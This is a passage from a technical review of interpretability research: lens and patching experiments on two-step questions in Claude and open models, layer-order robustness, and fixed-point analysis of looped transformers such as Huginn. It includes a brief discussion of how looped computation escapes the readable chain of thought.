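### Two-step questions

For the question about the animal that spins webs, the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's first choice changed from 8 to 6. They then tried 50 similar prompts, drawing each replacement at random from the same category, and counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fit the replacement became the model's first choice. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

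A successful swap doesn't by itself prove that there were two steps. The "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", and the "ant" direction a little of "6", so the swap might insert the new answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers and compared the effects of the two swaps in different ranges of layers. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate value took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If "spider" had worked only through the "8" inside it, both swaps would have taken effect at the same depth.

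Nanda describes a more elaborate version of the same problem, using a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. Perhaps the network never takes the step from France to Paris. It might recognise a general "Frenchness" in the word "champagne", recognise separately that the question asks for a capital, and add the two:

v_Paris = f_French + c_capital
v_France = f_French + c_country

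If the directions for China and Beijing have the same structure, the two swaps make exactly the same change to the hidden state:

v_China − v_France = f_Chinese − f_French = v_Beijing − v_Paris

Exchanging the countries would then be as effective as exchanging the capitals at every depth. In Claude, however, exchanging the intermediate value was clearly more effective in the layers between the two steps, so Nanda considers this explanation unlikely there. Questions about legs also suit this test better than questions about capitals, because "eight" and "spider" less obviously have something in common than "Paris" and "France" do.

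The team also built directions for the intermediate values without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each direction into a part that up to 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from affecting the lens part in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. Using the full direction from a probe therefore changes much that has little to do with the answer, which makes side effects more likely.

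Some intermediate values are strategies rather than facts. In one experiment, a model was told that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and that it should consider whether to repeat or switch. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one. Swapping the two sets of words reversed the model's choice between A and B in both cases. Nanda finds this example particularly convincing because he sees no good reason for the model to represent a strategy at the full stop unless it uses that strategy to work out the letter.

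The depth at which a concept matters can also depend on the task. In another experiment, the team gave a model sentences that implied a concept such as France and asked it to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Removing the "France" direction between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected how well the model named France, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked to name something else. Removing the direction between layers 75 and 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Testing only one instruction would have given an incomplete account of when the network uses the concept.

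### When the first step finishes too late

When one step in a network depends on the result of an earlier one, a delay in the earlier step can leave too few layers for the later one. Biran and colleagues studied this in six open models. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata and compared those a model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering correctly about each fact separately. For example, a model might correctly name the performer of "Imagine" and John Lennon's spouse, but fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

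The researchers read the hidden states with a method called Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a second prompt. This prompt contains short descriptions of a few well-known names and ends in the placeholder "x". The copied state replaces the one at "x", and the model continues the text. If the continuation describes John Lennon, the researchers count him as decodable from that state. They looked for the intermediate value at the last token of "Imagine" and for the answer at the last token of the question. The table shows the average layer at which each first became decodable, and the share of incorrect answers they could correct with a method described below.

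| Model | Layers | Intermediate value: correct / failed questions | Answer: correct / failed questions | Failures rescued at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 | 56% |
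| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 62% |

In all six models, the intermediate value became decodable before the answer on average. The evidence that it appeared later in questions the models got wrong is weaker. In LLaMA 3 8B it appeared three layers later, but in two of the other models it appeared slightly earlier.

The order is also less clear at the last token. In some questions the intermediate value became decodable there too, and in three of the six models it did so later on average than the answer. These averages come from different sets of questions, so they don't show that the order was reversed in any single question. Patchscopes may also make a value seem available too early, because it can insert a state from a late layer into an early one, which gives the model more layers to process it. This could help explain why the correct answer was decodable in 33–65% of the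 questions that the models got wrong.

The team blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last token in windows of seven layers to check whether the intermediate value reaches that token. With this test and two kinds of readout, they found signs of the transfer in 78–97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. The result of the first step seems to form at one position and then move to another, where the network looks up the second fact.

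The second lookup happens in higher layers, which may not contain the necessary fact. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They recorded the hidden state at a later layer, ran the same question again, inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue. The model could then process its earlier result through more layers, without any new information. Back-patching produced the correct answer for 32–66% of the questions the model had originally gotten wrong, depending on the model and the position.

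These percentages count a question as rescued if any combination of a later and an earlier layer worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, so some successes may be luck. A useful control would be to insert states from unrelated questions in the same number of places and count how often the correct answer appears. But the pattern of successes does support the explanation. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at the last token worked best when it copied the state from the upper layers into the lower ones, where the network normally looks up the first fact.

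Back-patching can't distinguish between the possible causes of the failure. The upper layers may not contain the fact, the network may pass on the intermediate value before it is ready, or the model may run out of layers. All three follow from the limitation that Mozer and colleagues describe, which is that late layers can't send their results back to early ones within a forward pass. In Claude Opus 4.5, a newer and much larger model, the 21 didn't reach first place until 71% of the way through the network, which left less than a third of the layers for the doubling and the last addition.

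When a model writes "John Lennon", the name re-enters the network at the first layer, much as back-patching returns a hidden state to a lower layer. Biran and colleagues expect that writing out the steps would improve answers far more than back-patching. Nanda likewise argues that the limited number of steps in a forward pass encourages models to put intermediate values into the chain of thought, especially on the hardest tasks.

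### How strict is the order of the layers?

Experiments from 2024 suggest that layers depend less strictly on the layer before them than the two-step results might imply. Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark deleted single layers from five language models and swapped neighbouring layers. Kowshik and Loftus (2024) report in *Transformer Stages* that the models kept up to 95% of their original accuracy. The models tolerated both changes well in the middle layers but were sensitive to them in the first and last layers.

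Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark used these differences to divide the network into four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** The first layers combine word fragments and nearby words into meaningful units.
2. **Feature engineering.** The early to middle layers build up a description of the text, mainly through attention.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** The middle to late layers turn this description into candidates for the next token, mainly through the feedforward networks.
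4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layers suppress irrelevant features and adjust the model's confidence.

The layers can tolerate reordering because each one adds its result to the hidden state. Suppose one layer adds g₁ and the next adds g₂, each calculated from the state that the layer receives. The two possible orders give

h + g₁(h) + g₂(h + g₁(h))

h + g₂(h) + g₁(h + g₂(h))

If neither layer's result depends much on what the other adds, both expressions are close to h + g₁(h) + g₂(h), and the order matters little. If g₂ depends on the result of g₁, as doubling 21 depends on first having the 21, swapping the layers should cause an error. Robustness to reordering therefore shows that many neighbouring middle layers work largely independently of each other.

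This is compatible with the order found in arithmetic. Swapping two adjacent layers moves each by only one position, and the gap between 21 and 42 would correspond to two or three layers in a 32-layer network, so those two steps would usually stay in order. Overall accuracy is also an imprecise measure here, because a model could keep most of it while failing on the problems that require several steps.

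Later studies found similar divisions by other means. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Sonnet 4.5 in 2026, the readings fell into four ranges. The readings were noisy in the first third of the model's depth. From there to about 58%, intermediate values mostly appeared only with the Jacobian lens. Between 58% and 92%, they increasingly appeared with the logit lens too. In the last layers, all three lenses gave the same next token. Nanda and two colleagues compared how similarly different layers of the open model Qwen 3.6 27B represent the same inputs, and saw four or five overlapping bands with less distinct boundaries than in Claude.

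*Evolution of LLM Stages*, an informal project by Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues on Llama models of different sizes, found that blocking attention from the subject of a question to its last tokens reduced accuracy mainly when applied in layers between 40% and 70% of the model's depth. This supports a middle stage in which facts move from the subject to the last tokens, where the model uses them. None of these later comparisons repeats the deletion and reordering of layers, so they support the division into stages but don't test how strict the order is within a stage.

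### Shortcuts and parallel streams

A network can retrieve a fact before it processes the words that make that fact relevant. Nanda gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Research on factual recall suggests that the network looks up many facts about Jordan, including basketball and Chicago, as soon as it processes his surname, and selects the relevant one later. A researcher might therefore decode "basketball" at the word "Jordan" and wrongly conclude that the network had already selected it as the answer.

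A similar gap can occur between layers. Gandikota and colleagues trained probes to find the layer at which a model has enough information to answer. In larger models, the probes succeeded in the early layers, but intervening on those layers had little effect on the output. The layers that did influence the output came seven to nine layers later. The team suspects that the probes may have responded to early traces of the information, before the network had developed it into a usable form. An order based on probes alone could therefore place the answer well before the network uses it.

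In other cases there may be no single sequence to find. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) examined questions whose answers depend on the year, such as who held an office in 2022. They used transcoders, which are trained substitutes for a model's feedforward networks. A transcoder breaks a feedforward network's computation into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The main model they studied was Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers.

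Govindan and colleagues found that features for recognising that a number is a year, identifying which year, and connecting it to events overlapped across layers rather than appearing one after another. General features, such as one for four-digit numbers that represent years, were concentrated in layers 4 to 7, but features for particular years also began at layer 4. A feature for the names of politicians and celebrities was also present at layer 4, and one for language about the coronavirus pandemic was present by layer 7. The researchers conclude that information flows through parallel streams that converge in the middle layers.

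The overlap makes a strict division by layer unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the streams are independent. A general feature in layer 4 could feed a feature for 2022 in layer 6. To test for this dependence, researchers would have to suppress the general features and check whether the features for particular years still become active.

The researchers suppressed all 31 general features and measured how the model's answers changed. For 2020, they took the probability of an answer that fits "most recently" rather than the named year, and subtracted the probability of the answer for 2020. The difference rose from −0.052 to +0.036, so the model came to favour the more recent answer. Suppressing 31 randomly chosen features left the difference almost unchanged at −0.050. The general features therefore help the model use the year, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do so before, after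 or alongside the other features.

These findings don't contradict the ones for arithmetic. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the network can't double the sum until it has the sum, unless it rearranges the calculation. When a question combines a year with an office, the network can process both at once and combine them later. Biran and colleagues also say that other routes probably exist alongside the one they describe for two-step questions. So evidence that a network works through one task in sequence is no reason to assume that it does so in another.

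### Repeating the tests on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's hidden states, so independent confirmation must come from open models. The 2024 study of LLaMA and Pythia models used a different tool and supports the basic order of steps in two-step questions, but it does not compare swaps of the intermediate value with swaps of the answer at different depths. In the Gemma-3-4B example from *J-Space*, the logit lens showed "spider" first and then "eight" at layer 29, but this is a single prompt without an intervention. Zahedi and colleagues successfully swapped countries in the same model, but the prompt named those countries, so the swaps don't test an unstated first step.

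Nanda and his colleagues Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia made the most direct attempt at replication, using Qwen 3.6 27B. They calculated a Jacobian lens from 25 prompts and prepared new test questions. Swapping the intermediate value at first seemed to have a weak effect on two-step factual questions. But closer inspection showed that swapping the answer always worked better, as one would expect if the directions for the intermediate value and the answer were merely related. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. The arithmetic test failed altogether, which he says may be due to errors in the experiment or to the weaker model.

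The team reproduced the multilingual results in an open model, for both the readings and the interventions. In the original test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small". The lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers, and swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long". The reproduction supports the view that the open model also uses an unspoken intermediate value, but without a comparison of depths, it doesn't establish the order of the steps.

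*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) extends the method to two open looped models. A single lens aimed at the final state failed on both, so the researchers calculated several lenses with different targets. Intervening along the resulting directions changed the models' answers as expected for the inserted concept. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, describes an unsuccessful attempt on a much older and smaller model.

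The evidence that a network uses 21 before 42 thus comes mainly from Claude models, which their own developer tested. Researchers who want to repeat the test can start with the ready-made lenses that Neuronpedia (2026), a website for inspecting language models, provides for 36 open models. Its developers warn that swaps in smaller models easily become too strong and work better over fewer layers. Researchers also need a narrow range of layers to tell when each swap takes effect. It would help to use questions about legs instead of capitals, and to confirm first that the model can answer them without writing out intermediate steps.

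## Following the hidden state as a dynamical system, with and without loops

Researchers use lenses, probes and swaps to test for a value they have named in advance, such as 21. Dynamical systems analysis doesn't require them to name one. They treat the hidden state as a point that moves from step to step, and study where it is heading, whether it comes to rest, and what happens when it is pushed off its path. The method suits looped models better than ordinary transformers because looped models repeat one rule.

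### Fixed points and eigenvalues

Suppose a network applies one rule f at every step:

h(t+1) = f(h(t))

The analysis starts with a search for fixed points, the states h* that the rule leaves unchanged, so that f(h*) = h*. To find them, a computer can start from states that occur in normal runs and adjust each state h to minimize the distance between h and f(h).

The next step is to linearise the rule around a fixed point, which means replacing it with a simple multiplication that is accurate nearby. Let δ be a small displacement from h*. One step later, the displacement is approximately

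δ(t+1) = J δ(t)

where J is the Jacobian of f at h*, the same kind of table of derivatives that the Jacobian lens averages. J usually has special directions v, called eigenvectors, that it stretches or shrinks without turning: J v = λ v. The factor λ is the eigenvalue. After k steps, a displacement along v is λ^k times its original size.

An eigenvalue of 0.9 removes a tenth of a disturbance at each step, so half of it is left after ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 steps. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, halving it takes 69 steps, and with exactly 1 the disturbance never fades. With 1.1 it doubles about every 7.3 steps. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation. A pair with size 0.9 and an angle of 60° turns a disturbance through a full circle in six steps while shrinking it to 53%. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, nearby states move towards the fixed point, which is then an attractor.

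David Sussillo and Omri Barak used this method in 2013 to work out how trained recurrent networks solve their tasks. One of their networks had to remember the last setting of each of three switches. This network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of settings, and unstable fixed points between them that guided the state from one memory to another when a switch flipped.

In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the method to recurrent networks that read a review word by word and classified it as positive or negative. The fixed points lay roughly along a line. The eigenvalues were close to 1 along this line, so the state kept its position there, while disturbances in other directions faded. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line and negative words the other, so its position was a running score that the network could use to classify the review.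 This line attractor is a good example of what the method can achieve, because the researchers connected the geometry to both the input words and the output.

### What changes when every layer has its own rule

In an ordinary transformer, layer l applies a rule of its own:

h(l+1) = f_l(h(l))

A state that layer 12 leaves unchanged may change at layer 13, so there is generally no fixed point for the whole network. We also cannot run a 32-layer model for another hundred steps to see where its state would end up. The hidden state at one position is only part of the system, because attention brings in information from other positions.

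The eigenvalues lose much of their meaning too, since they no longer multiply from one step to the next. Take two layers that act on a displacement with two numbers:

A(x, y) = (2y, 0)

B(x, y) = (0, 2x)

A and B both have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either of them twice turns any displacement into (0, 0). But applying B and then A turns (1, 0) into (4, 0). This disturbance quadruples, although someone who looked at the layers separately would expect every disturbance to vanish. To find out how a disturbance travels through a transformer, a researcher has to follow it through the layers or multiply their Jacobians.

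Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed disturbances through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which the hidden states varied most, and laid a grid of points over the resulting plane. They then ran a sentence through the model, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with a state from the grid, and tracked where it went. When they replaced the state at layer 7, 15 or 23, it tended to return towards its original path. When they replaced it at layer 0, it often ended up far away. The results varied even more at layer 31, where hardly any depth is left for recovery.

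The recovery suggests that the middle layers correct some errors, but the disturbance was drastic. A grid state keeps only two coordinates and sets the rest to their averages over all recorded states, so it may be as unnatural as the patched states that Grant and colleagues warn about. Returning to the old path in a two-dimensional plot also doesn't show that the model recovered the lost content or would still predict the same word. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the model may respond differently to subtler changes.

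### From rotation towards symmetry

Their next study, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), replaces these large jumps with infinitesimal ones. They calculated the full Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 samples of text. They also had an untrained version of OLMo, which let them separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

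About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, which the paper takes as a sign that the models pass information through rotations at every depth. That figure is less remarkable than it seems, because a matrix of the same size filled with independent, normally distributed random numbers has on average only about √(2 × 4,096 / π) ≈ 51 real eigenvalues, so nearly 99% are complex.

A more informative measure compares the 64 directions to which a layer responds most strongly with the 64 directions in which that response appears. The overlap is 1 if they are the same, as in a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama, the overlap rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to about 0.70 at layer 29. Llama's early layers are dominated by rotation in the sense that they take in information along one set of directions and write it along another. They also stretched some directions about a million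 times more than others, whereas a pure rotation would preserve all lengths.

Much of the symmetry in the late layers comes from the architecture. Each layer adds its result to the state it received, so its Jacobian is J = I + R, where the identity matrix I stands for the part passed on unchanged and R for what the layer computes. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed I, which is symmetric, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. R also fell from 96% to 52% of the size of J from the early to the late layers. The late layers are therefore more symmetric mainly because they change the state proportionally less, while their own computations remain far from symmetric.

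Training made OLMo less symmetric, most of all in the early and middle layers, and this produced the gradient from rotation towards symmetry. The overlap fell from 0.95 before training to 0.65 after it in the middle layers, and from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late ones.

The study also multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to measure how many directions of disturbance persist through the last layer. This number, calculated as effective rank, was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For the whole OLMo network, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after.

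Eigenvalues alone don't explain this narrowing. For example, a layer that turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, but it turns a displacement of (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), and after seven applications the displacement is still longer than at the start. Mathematicians call such a matrix non-normal. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal interactions from Llama's Jacobians but kept all the eigenvalues, the effective rank across the network rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

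The paper concludes that the narrowing limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry from input to output. This conclusion is too strong, because effective rank gives most weight to the directions with the largest amplification. If a network amplifies one direction a hundredfold and passes another on at its original strength, the effective rank is about 1.001, although both directions reach the output. The calculation also ran each layer on a single token with no preceding text, so attention could not bring in information from earlier tokens. The eigenvalues come from a Jacobian averaged over all the samples, and this average may not resemble the Jacobian for any one of them.

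### Replacing many layers with a few repeated ones

A transformer would suit dynamical analysis better if many of its layers did nearly the same thing. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested whether a few repeated blocks could replace all the layers of a vision transformer. They compared the hidden states at every pair of layers and grouped similar neighbouring layers together. For each group, they trained one block to reproduce the hidden states of all the group's layers by running repeatedly on its own output.

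Copies of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, classified images with 81.2% accuracy using two blocks and 83.0% using three, compared with 84.5% for the original. The gap was larger for labelling every part of an image, where the copies scored 39.6 with two blocks and 43.0 with three. The original scored 47.5, and a smaller model from the same family scored 44.6.

Similar hidden states are not enough for such a replacement. When each block was trained only on correct inputs from the original network, accuracy fell to 3.9%, because small errors accumulated once the block ran on its own output. Including the block's own outputs in training raised accuracy to 72.7%. In another test, swapping layers within a group preserved accuracy, whereas swapping in a layer from another group destroyed it. This supports the view that the layers in a group have similar functions.

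The repeated rule varies slightly, however, because each block receives a learned signal indicating which layer it is imitating. Adding this signal improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Jacobs and colleagues also found untrained vision transformers easier to imitate than trained ones. A good imitation therefore does not prove that training produced a repeated procedure, since the additive design already makes neighbouring layers similar.

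The states in DINOv2 grow longer with depth, so they have no fixed point in the ordinary sense. The similarity between each state's direction and the direction at the last layer rose smoothly to 1. But it equals 1 at the last layer by definition, and it will approach 1 smoothly in any network whose last steps are small. The disturbance test is better evidence of an attractor. After a small push, the direction bent back towards its original path on average, except for the token that collects information for classification, which became more sensitive to disturbances in the late layers.

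### What happens when a model really loops

In looped models, the original method applies directly. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues ran four such models for 128 loops on school mathematics problems. The four included Huginn, a 3.5-billion-weight model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, and a Llama model that was given a loop after its original training. For each layer, the team measured the state's distance from its value in loop 128, which they treated as an approximate fixed point.

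| Model | Layers in the loop | Loops in training | Does the input re-enter in every loop? | Does the state settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No, it keeps drifting |

In the three models that settle, each layer approaches its own fixed point. In a toy example with two layers, the first turns x into 0.5x + 3 and the second subtracts 2, so a whole loop turns x into 0.5x + 1. Starting from 10, the value at the end of each loop is 6, then 4, then 3, and it approaches 2. At 2, the first layer still changes the value to 4 and the second changes it back to 2, so the state keeps changing within each loop even though it is the same at the end of every loop.

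Each layer then receives almost the same input in every loop, so it does almost the same thing each time. Blayney and colleagues found that the stages of inference seen in ordinary transformers repeat in each loop instead of stretching across all the loops. Huginn also has a repeating pattern, but it doesn't resemble that of any ordinary transformer they knew.

Whether a loop settles depends partly on whether the original input re-enters each time. In untrained 12-layer models, every design without this input was unstable. The team explains the difference by splitting the update into three parts:

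x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R

Here e is the input, the matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over, and R contains the nonlinear computation of the layers. Without R, the state can settle only if the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1 in absolute value. When the input is not repeated, A is the identity matrix and this eigenvalue is exactly 1. In three trained models with an added loop, it was between 0.45 and 0.52, so the linear part alone would reduce a disturbance to less than 1% of its original size within eight loops. This estimate ignores R, which contains most of the layers' computation.

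To test the explanation, Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number ρ in small models and trained them with at most 16 loops. With ρ = 0.25, the models kept the same stages and predicted text equally well when run for up to 128 loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted and the predictions got worse beyond 16 loops.

The states of a few tokens don't settle. Geiping and colleagues had noticed that some orbit or keep drifting in one direction. On the mathematics problems, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did this. A long prompt describing the model's personality raised this to 0.14%, and 2.81% of the problems then contained at least one such token. The team set the thresholds for these categories by eye, so the exact figures are uncertain, but such behaviour was rare with every setting they tried.

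Different tokens in a text also settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as settled once its state changes by less than 2% per loop and stays below that limit. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. The same loop can therefore fall at different stages of the process for different tokens.

A 2% limit is loose compared with the one in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026), which counts a state as a fixed point only if one more loop changes it by less than a billionth of its length. The trained model in that study performed its task without reaching any fixed point, so a state can be useful without settling. A report that a state converged means little unless it gives the threshold and the number of loops observed.

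### Smaller steps

The path towards a resting state can be straight or winding. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, examined a GPT-2-style model with 12 layers and three loops. Within each loop, the change from one repetition to the next shrank rapidly over 5 to 10 repetitions. The changes between loops were much larger.

Pappone and colleagues also report that the angle between consecutive steps increased toward a right angle, settling at about 50–60° (a cosine of about 0.5 to 0.65). The state therefore follows a curved path, but each step still goes partly in the same direction as the one before. They interpret this pattern as fine adjustment within a loop. Their measurements come from one small model and don't show what the adjustments accomplish.

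A small step does not reliably show that the computation has finished. The team compared rules for ending the loops early. When a model stopped as soon as its steps fell below a generous size limit, its predictions became noticeably worse. Stopping only after two successive steps had become nearly identical in both size and direction cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, with no noticeable loss in prediction quality. However, this second rule would also stop a state that is still moving steadily in a straight line, since its steps are identical.

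### Are loops steps of reasoning?

Suppose a looped model has to calculate (4 + 17) × 2. It might produce 21 in the third loop and use it to produce 42 in the fifth. Or a vague representation of 42 might appear in the first loop and become clearer with each later loop. In both cases, the hidden state can follow a smooth path with shrinking steps and end at the same fixed point.

Measurements taken after a looped model's state has settled can't distinguish between the different procedures that models learn. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) explains that once a state reaches a fixed point, every further loop returns the same state, however it got there. The study trained 64 looped transformers until they solved every problem of the length used in training. On longer problems their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, so they had evidently learned very different procedures. No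 measurement of the last loops predicted which models would succeed. For example, skipping one of these loops never made a correct answer wrong in any of the 50 models where this could be tested. Taken alone, that result could be mistaken for evidence that the loops do nothing.

*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* provides more direct evidence from the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that repeatedly revises its hidden state before it outputs a solution. The paper examines the model on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles. The model formed its first hypotheses early, and its internal features then fell into nearly periodic patterns that mostly stabilised the solution and did little to improve it. Runs with different starting states separated within the first few rounds and settled in different regions of the hidden-state space. Failed runs stayed in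 a stable wrong state instead of continuing to search. Adding noise to the starting state and making several attempts raised the success rate without retraining.

This looks more like guessing and settling than like a person filling in one square after another. In a stepwise solution, each new digit depends on those already in place, and later rounds should keep producing new conclusions.

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) finds more use for the later rounds. It trains looped models so that their stable fixed points correspond to correct solutions. During training, the models start from random states and receive noise along the way, which is meant to make the correct solutions reachable from many starting points. The paper measures progress by the residual ‖f(z; x) − z‖, the distance that the state z for puzzle x moves in one more round.

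On the same kind of Sudoku, an ordinary 64-layer network solved 2.6% of the puzzles, the Tiny Recursive Model 84.8% and the Equilibrium Reasoner 99.8%. Easy puzzles needed between one and five rounds. Training used at most 16 rounds, but results on hard puzzles kept improving when up to 1,024 were allowed, equivalent to more than 40,000 layers. Across different numbers of rounds and restarts, lower residuals were associated with fewer errors.

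Huang and colleagues also show when additional rounds don't help. If a puzzle has both a correct and a wrong attractor, a run may settle in the wrong one, and more rounds will only bring it closer to the wrong solution. Restarting from another random state gives the model another chance to reach the correct one. If no attractor corresponds to the right answer, neither more rounds nor more starts will find it. A low residual is therefore a sign of a correct answer only in models where researchers have established that link, and even there it doesn't guarantee one.

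The two accounts of Sudoku are easier to reconcile than they appear. Huang and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if every square is correct. If a state has most squares right early on and corrects the last two much later, it would seem to be merely stabilising, even though those last corrections would turn a failure into a success. The models and their training also differ. Neither accuracy nor the residual can show whether the later corrections follow from the earlier ones.

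For language models, the obvious test is to look for intermediate results between the loops. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Wenquan Lu and colleagues used the logit lens and a related readout to track the ranks of intermediate and final results while Huginn worked on arithmetic problems. They found only limited evidence of an interpretable sequence of steps, and what they could read depended heavily on the layer within the loop and on the readout. Blayney and colleagues report that the lens's predictions also went through a cycle in each loop.

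We would expect this kind of cycle if every layer has its own fixed point. Measurements taken at each layer in order would then rise and fall within each loop even after the state has settled, so measuring progress requires comparing the same layer across loops. In Huginn, when compared this way, probes trained to pick the right answer to science questions became much more accurate over about the first 10 loops, then stopped improving. That is compatible with either a series of steps or the gradual sharpening of one answer.

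Failing to find a readable sequence is weak evidence that none exists, because a state may hold a partial sum in a form that neither of Lu and colleagues' tools can detect. Patching would be a stronger test. If the third loop produces 21 and the fifth uses it, replacing 21 with 30 should change the answer to 60, but only if the replacement is made between those two loops. A model that only refines its answer would have no 21 to replace, so patching would not produce this result.

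### What the loops leave unreported

Huginn runs the two layers at each end once and loops the four in the middle. With 32 loops, it applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers for each token it writes. None of the intermediate states appears in the text, so a chain of thought from such a model could correctly describe how one sentence depends on another and still omit all the computation between one word and the next. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' terms, the loops lengthen the serial computation a model can do without writing a readable token.

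The output also doesn't show how the model reached its resting state. When a Sudoku solver starts from many random states and selects the result that has settled best, the user sees only the completed grid, not the failed starts or the solutions that the model produced and then dropped. This matters little for Sudoku, because anyone can check the grid against the rules. But there may be no such check for a medical or legal question, and a stable wrong state would produce an answer as fluent as a stable right one. Blayney and colleagues warn that moving computation out of the chain of thought makes models harder to interpret and control, and they call for more research before anyone deploys such systems at scale.

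Recording the hidden states restores some of this information, but only if the researcher can interpret the path. A smooth curve is poor evidence of orderly reasoning. Each layer adds a limited change to the previous state, so neighbouring points lie close together whatever the network is doing. Projecting the path onto two dimensions makes it look even smoother. Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proved in 2018 that PCA turns even a long random walk in many dimensions into a smooth, regular curve.

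Some patterns in a plot come from the way the data is plotted. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) plotted each number in the hidden state against its rate of change from layer to layer, and counted an average of 10.74 rotations. The daily temperature would also go in circles on such a plot. While it rises, its rate of change is positive, so the point moves right in the upper half, and while it falls, the rate is negative, so the point moves left in the lower half. The rotations vanished when they shuffled the order of the layers, but that only confirms that neighbouring layers are related.

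The shape of a path is also easy to overinterpret. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) measured how sharply the hidden state turns between layers in three small language models. The average turn was 41–48° for analogies and reasoning problems, compared with 15–18° for small variations in wording. They suggest that curvature reflects the complexity of the computation. The difference disappeared in untrained models and when they shuffled the layers.

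Neither control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the prompts themselves differed. Reasoning problems contain different words from prompts such as "a cat" and are often longer. The team also used the hidden state of a single token for prompts about one word but averaged over all tokens for longer prompts, which could affect the angles. A fairer comparison would use prompts of equal length with almost the same words, such as a request to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 and a request to copy it. If the path still bends more for the calculation, the next test is to push the state along the bend and see whether the answer changes as the interpretation predicts.

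## Comparing the order of layers with the time course of human thought

The path of a hidden state is hard to interpret by itself, so some researchers compare it with a person answering the same question, whose timing they can measure independently. People hesitate over some questions more than others, type an answer and delete it, or move the mouse towards the wrong option before changing course. If a model's prediction goes through similar changes from layer to layer, the two processes may have something in common.

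In this comparison, "early" and "late" describe only the depth at which the answer becomes decodable, which can differ between easy and hard questions. A model with 32 layers runs all of them for every token, so it uses as much computation for an easy question as for a hard one of the same length.

### Turning layers into predictions about people

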